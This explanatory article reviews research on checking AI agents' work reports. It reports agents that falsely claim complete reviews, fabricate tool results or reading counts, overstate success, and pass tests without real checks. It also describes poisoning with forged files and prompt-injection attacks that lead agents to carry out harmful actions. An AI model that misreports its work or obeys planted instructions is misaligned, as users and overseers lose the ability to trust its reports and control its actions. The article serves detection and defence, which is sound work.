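Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened 219 of the proofs. The judging model classed its report as an omission, since "cross-checked" doesn't strictly mean "read", but most users would probably assume it had opened them all. Claude Opus 5 also left most of the proofs unopened and missed a defect, but its user knew the review was incomplete and where much of the remaining work was.

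Across all the tasks, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The tasks differed in difficulty, so part of this difference may be because more of the false claims occurred on harder tasks. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed even more defects (76.8%), but they didn't mislead the user about its completeness.

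In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to use helper agents reduced incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates probably don't apply to a folder of four files. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed most of the tasks against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The judging model's labels were fairly stable, since all eight repeated judgements agreed for 91.1% of the incomplete runs.

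Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the distinct lines. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. A mechanical check that the agent opened the file can't catch this mistake.

A final check should compare the files the agent says it read with the list of opened files in the trace, and correct the agent's account if they differ. The trace must come from software that the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from a hacking incident.

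### Errors, vague wording and fabrication

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 339 claims from agents' reports on real work with the records of that work. Users had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common fault, at 69.3%. For example, one agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done."

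The 69.3% figure applies to claims that users had already caught. The researchers also sampled 435 reports at random to estimate how common the problem is, and 162 of them (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

Some of these claims were errors about work the agent had actually done. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version. Software can correct errors like these by comparing the number or version with the record.

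Vague wording needs a different response, because each part of a vague statement may be true. In one of Smyth and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.6 Terra reported it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. The software could replace such verbs with counts of the files the agent listed, searched and read in full.

Fabrication means that a reported action or result has no basis in the trace, as when Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading 240. The term applies whatever the cause of the mismatch. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents across 13 mostly older models reported results from tools they had never run in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model.

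The harness caused much of this. Among the commercial models, 469 traces contained no completed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without running the tool. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of traces with this harness and 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Someone who saw only the false answers might have concluded that the models were trying to deceive.

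Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this. An agent's admission doesn't settle the question of intent either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables with three unsupported statements about a study's design. When challenged, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The source documents, which Sánchez checked, are better evidence than this reply, because the reply is also model output.

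### Confidence, receipts and automatic detection

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to which statements need checking. Sánchez gave six models 41 finance questions, three times each, first with only the documents they needed and then with those documents in a larger folder. Accuracy was 4 to 18 points lower with the larger folder. The models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. The grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional correction lowers the 72% to about 50%.

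Sánchez therefore asks for a receipt for each claim, meaning a pointer that another person can check against a saved file available to the reader. A citation is just a pointer that the model supplies. For claims about the lease, a locator with a saved copy of the passage meets this standard. For a claim about the agent's own work, the receipt would be an entry in the trace.

A language model can do much of this comparison. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the earlier record. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims that people had labelled, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. Given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. The detector was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because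 the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

Simpler rules can do much worse. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld answers after repeated tool errors or when a number appeared in no tool result. It withheld answers to 186 questions that a separate validator could score. The agent got 100 of those questions wrong in a comparison run without the monitor, but withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones on average. Some of this difference comes from variation between the two runs. The number rule did especially badly, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

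### Helping people oversee long runs

A complete trace is useful to software, but a person can't read hundreds of tool results for every answer. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could pick out the parts a person needs. They collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to an agent's decision. Eight models received the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

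With the original record, the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary software to group the record by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded, with links to the source. This raised the range to 37% to 61%. With the original record, the average for three of the models fell from about 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

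The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In one, a test of an online service had passed by reusing a saved response without contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only with the added review. These cases are demonstrations, and the main experiment measured how well models find evidence, so neither shows how much the method would improve people's oversight of an agent.

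For the lease question, one sentence can summarize the useful part of the trace: "The agent opened lease.pdf, renewal.pdf and notes.txt, but not listing.pdf." The tenant can then decide whether listing.pdf matters.

### A false file that passes the checks

Suppose someone adds a forged amendment.pdf to the tenant's folder. It is dated after the renewal and sets the deposit at $2,900. The agent reads it, reports $2,900 and cites the right page.

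| Check | Result for the $2,900 claim |
|---|---|
| Path, quotation and figure | All match amendment.pdf |
| Support | The passage establishes the claim |
| Tracing | The agent took the figure from the cited passage |
| Contradiction | The two earlier agreements give $2,000, but the later document takes precedence |

The contradiction check finds the conflict but resolves it in favour of the forged agreement, because that agreement has the later date. The rule that a later agreement overrides an earlier one is correct only when both agreements are genuine.

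In what security researchers call poisoning, someone adds false or malicious material to the documents a model uses. According to *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes "faithfully cited poisoned sources" as a separate category. Guo studies a related problem, in which the false answer comes from a planted source but the citation names a trusted one. A strict support check should reject that citation, because the trusted source doesn't support the claim. But the check reads only the cited source, so it wouldn't show which file caused the error.

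A planted document can mislead a system even when the correct evidence is available. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. With one planted passage per attack, the system cited that passage alongside the correct evidence in all 225 affected records. Every citation to the planted passage was traceable, and a reader who followed it would have found the false statement in the passage.

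Research agents that search for longer have the same weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents on 5,933 misleading documents. Other models consistently classified the documents as misleading, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions when writing their reports. A document's apparent authority and style affected how often this happened, while adding more misleading documents after the first had little effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible false document and left the true records available. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and cover fewer of the true records.

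### Instructions hidden in files

A planted file can also contain instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces with 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. In the basic test, agents read the planted instructions in 89% of runs and carried out the harmful action in 23%. The attack's success rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 67% for GLM 5.3 Flash.

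The attacks succeeded more often when the user had asked the agent to run a program that an attacker controlled. Average success rates then ranged from 73% to 84%, and GPT-6 Astra carried out the harmful action in 80% to 100% of runs. The rates for individual models are imprecise because each model attempted each case only once and all 180 cases came from 15 underlying tasks.

It seems important for agents to distinguish the user's request from the contents of a file. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) studied agents that write reusable instructions for themselves. One of the instructions GPT-OSS-120B learned was to turn directions found in a file into a checklist and carry them out, and attacks on it succeeded 87.5% of the time. In another setting, some of Qwen3.8-27B's learned instructions kept the user's request separate from the file's contents, and the model asked for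 confirmation or declined in all 40 test cases. The models and tasks also differed, so the learned instructions may not explain the whole gap.

A final check on the answer can miss these attacks. An agent could give the tenant the correct deposit and end date but also send the lease to a stranger. To catch this, the software has to compare every action in the trace with what the user authorised, preferably before the agent carries it out.

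### What the files alone can't establish

The software can record whether a file came from the landlord's known email address, a shared folder or an unknown download. This would help if amendment.pdf came from a stranger, but not if the sender had access to the landlord's account or the landlord sent a false document. The attackers in *APEX-Harm* included insiders with permission to add files.

Telling the model where a file came from may also have no effect. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested a model that chose between software packages using descriptions written by their publishers. Labelling each description with its source didn't stop any of 72 attacks. The model often repeated the label and then treated the claim as established. A warning that the descriptions were unverified reduced successful attacks to 51 of 72. A stricter rule would require the software to ask the tenant before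 letting a file of unknown origin change a contract term.

A saved hash can reveal changes to an existing document, such as a later edit to lease.pdf. But amendment.pdf was false from the start, so its hash would always match. Comparing the files before and after a run can also miss a temporary change. In some *APEX-Harm* attacks, a program altered files while the agent worked and restored them afterwards. To detect this, the software has to save the text the agent received.

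Independent corroboration tests a file's content as well as the file itself. The tenant could call the landlord on a number from the original lease, or look for a bank record of the extra payment. Two files that share a source don't corroborate each other independently, and an attacker can plant more than one file. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira et al., 2026) studies attacks in which several plausible documents reinforce each other. Failure to find confirmation doesn't prove forgery, because a genuine new amendment may be the only document that mentions the change.

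**Isolation** keeps the agent's account from influencing the checker. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, the checking models exchange structured results instead of sharing a conversation, and they can inspect files directly. An isolated checker is less likely to repeat the agent's unsupported claim to have read everything. Hidden instructions can also do less damage if the checker has no tools for sending messages or changing files. But the checker can still accept the same forgery the agent read. Another model may recognise a false statement about a well-known subject, but it has no independent knowledge of the tenant's deposit.

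According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a check provides evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. In the paper's example, an organiser lists the requirements for a conference schedule before asking the model anything, then tests some of them chosen at random. Rereading amendment.pdf doesn't meet this condition, because the forged figure will match every time. Calling the landlord comes much closer to meeting it, because a false figure would probably fail.

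### Why a minimal set can favour the forgery

A planted file often contains the whole false answer, while the truth may be spread across several genuine files. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions, with five planted passages added for each, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 92. When the researchers tested the planted passages one at a time, at least one produced the false answer by itself in 91 of those 92 cases.

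The deletion filter would tend to keep such a passage and drop everything else. In the tenant's folder, amendment.pdf alone supports the forged deposit, while establishing the correct one takes both lease.pdf and renewal.pdf. The filter would therefore remove both signed agreements, the note and the listing from the evidence for the deposit. If the model then rewrote its answer from the remaining evidence, it would have nothing to support $2,000.

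The same could happen in the building-rules system. When one passage was planted, it made up about 22% of the references in an answer. If that passage alone was enough to establish the false answer, a minimal set could contain only it.

Keeping more files doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that the number of retrieved passages affects whether planted passages dominate the clean evidence or compete with it. But *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 87% to 93% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model, and its success rate didn't fall as the researchers added clean passages. The extra files may be more useful to a contradiction check or a person than to the model that writes the answer.

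The software can keep the short list and still show what the answer depends on. It removes each cited file in turn and recomputes the answer from the rest of the folder. Without amendment.pdf, the deposit falls from $2,900 to $2,000, so the software can tell the tenant that one unconfirmed file accounts for the difference. This test would miss two forgeries that gave the same figure. It would also flag a genuine amendment, so the tenant would still have to ask the landlord which deposit is right.
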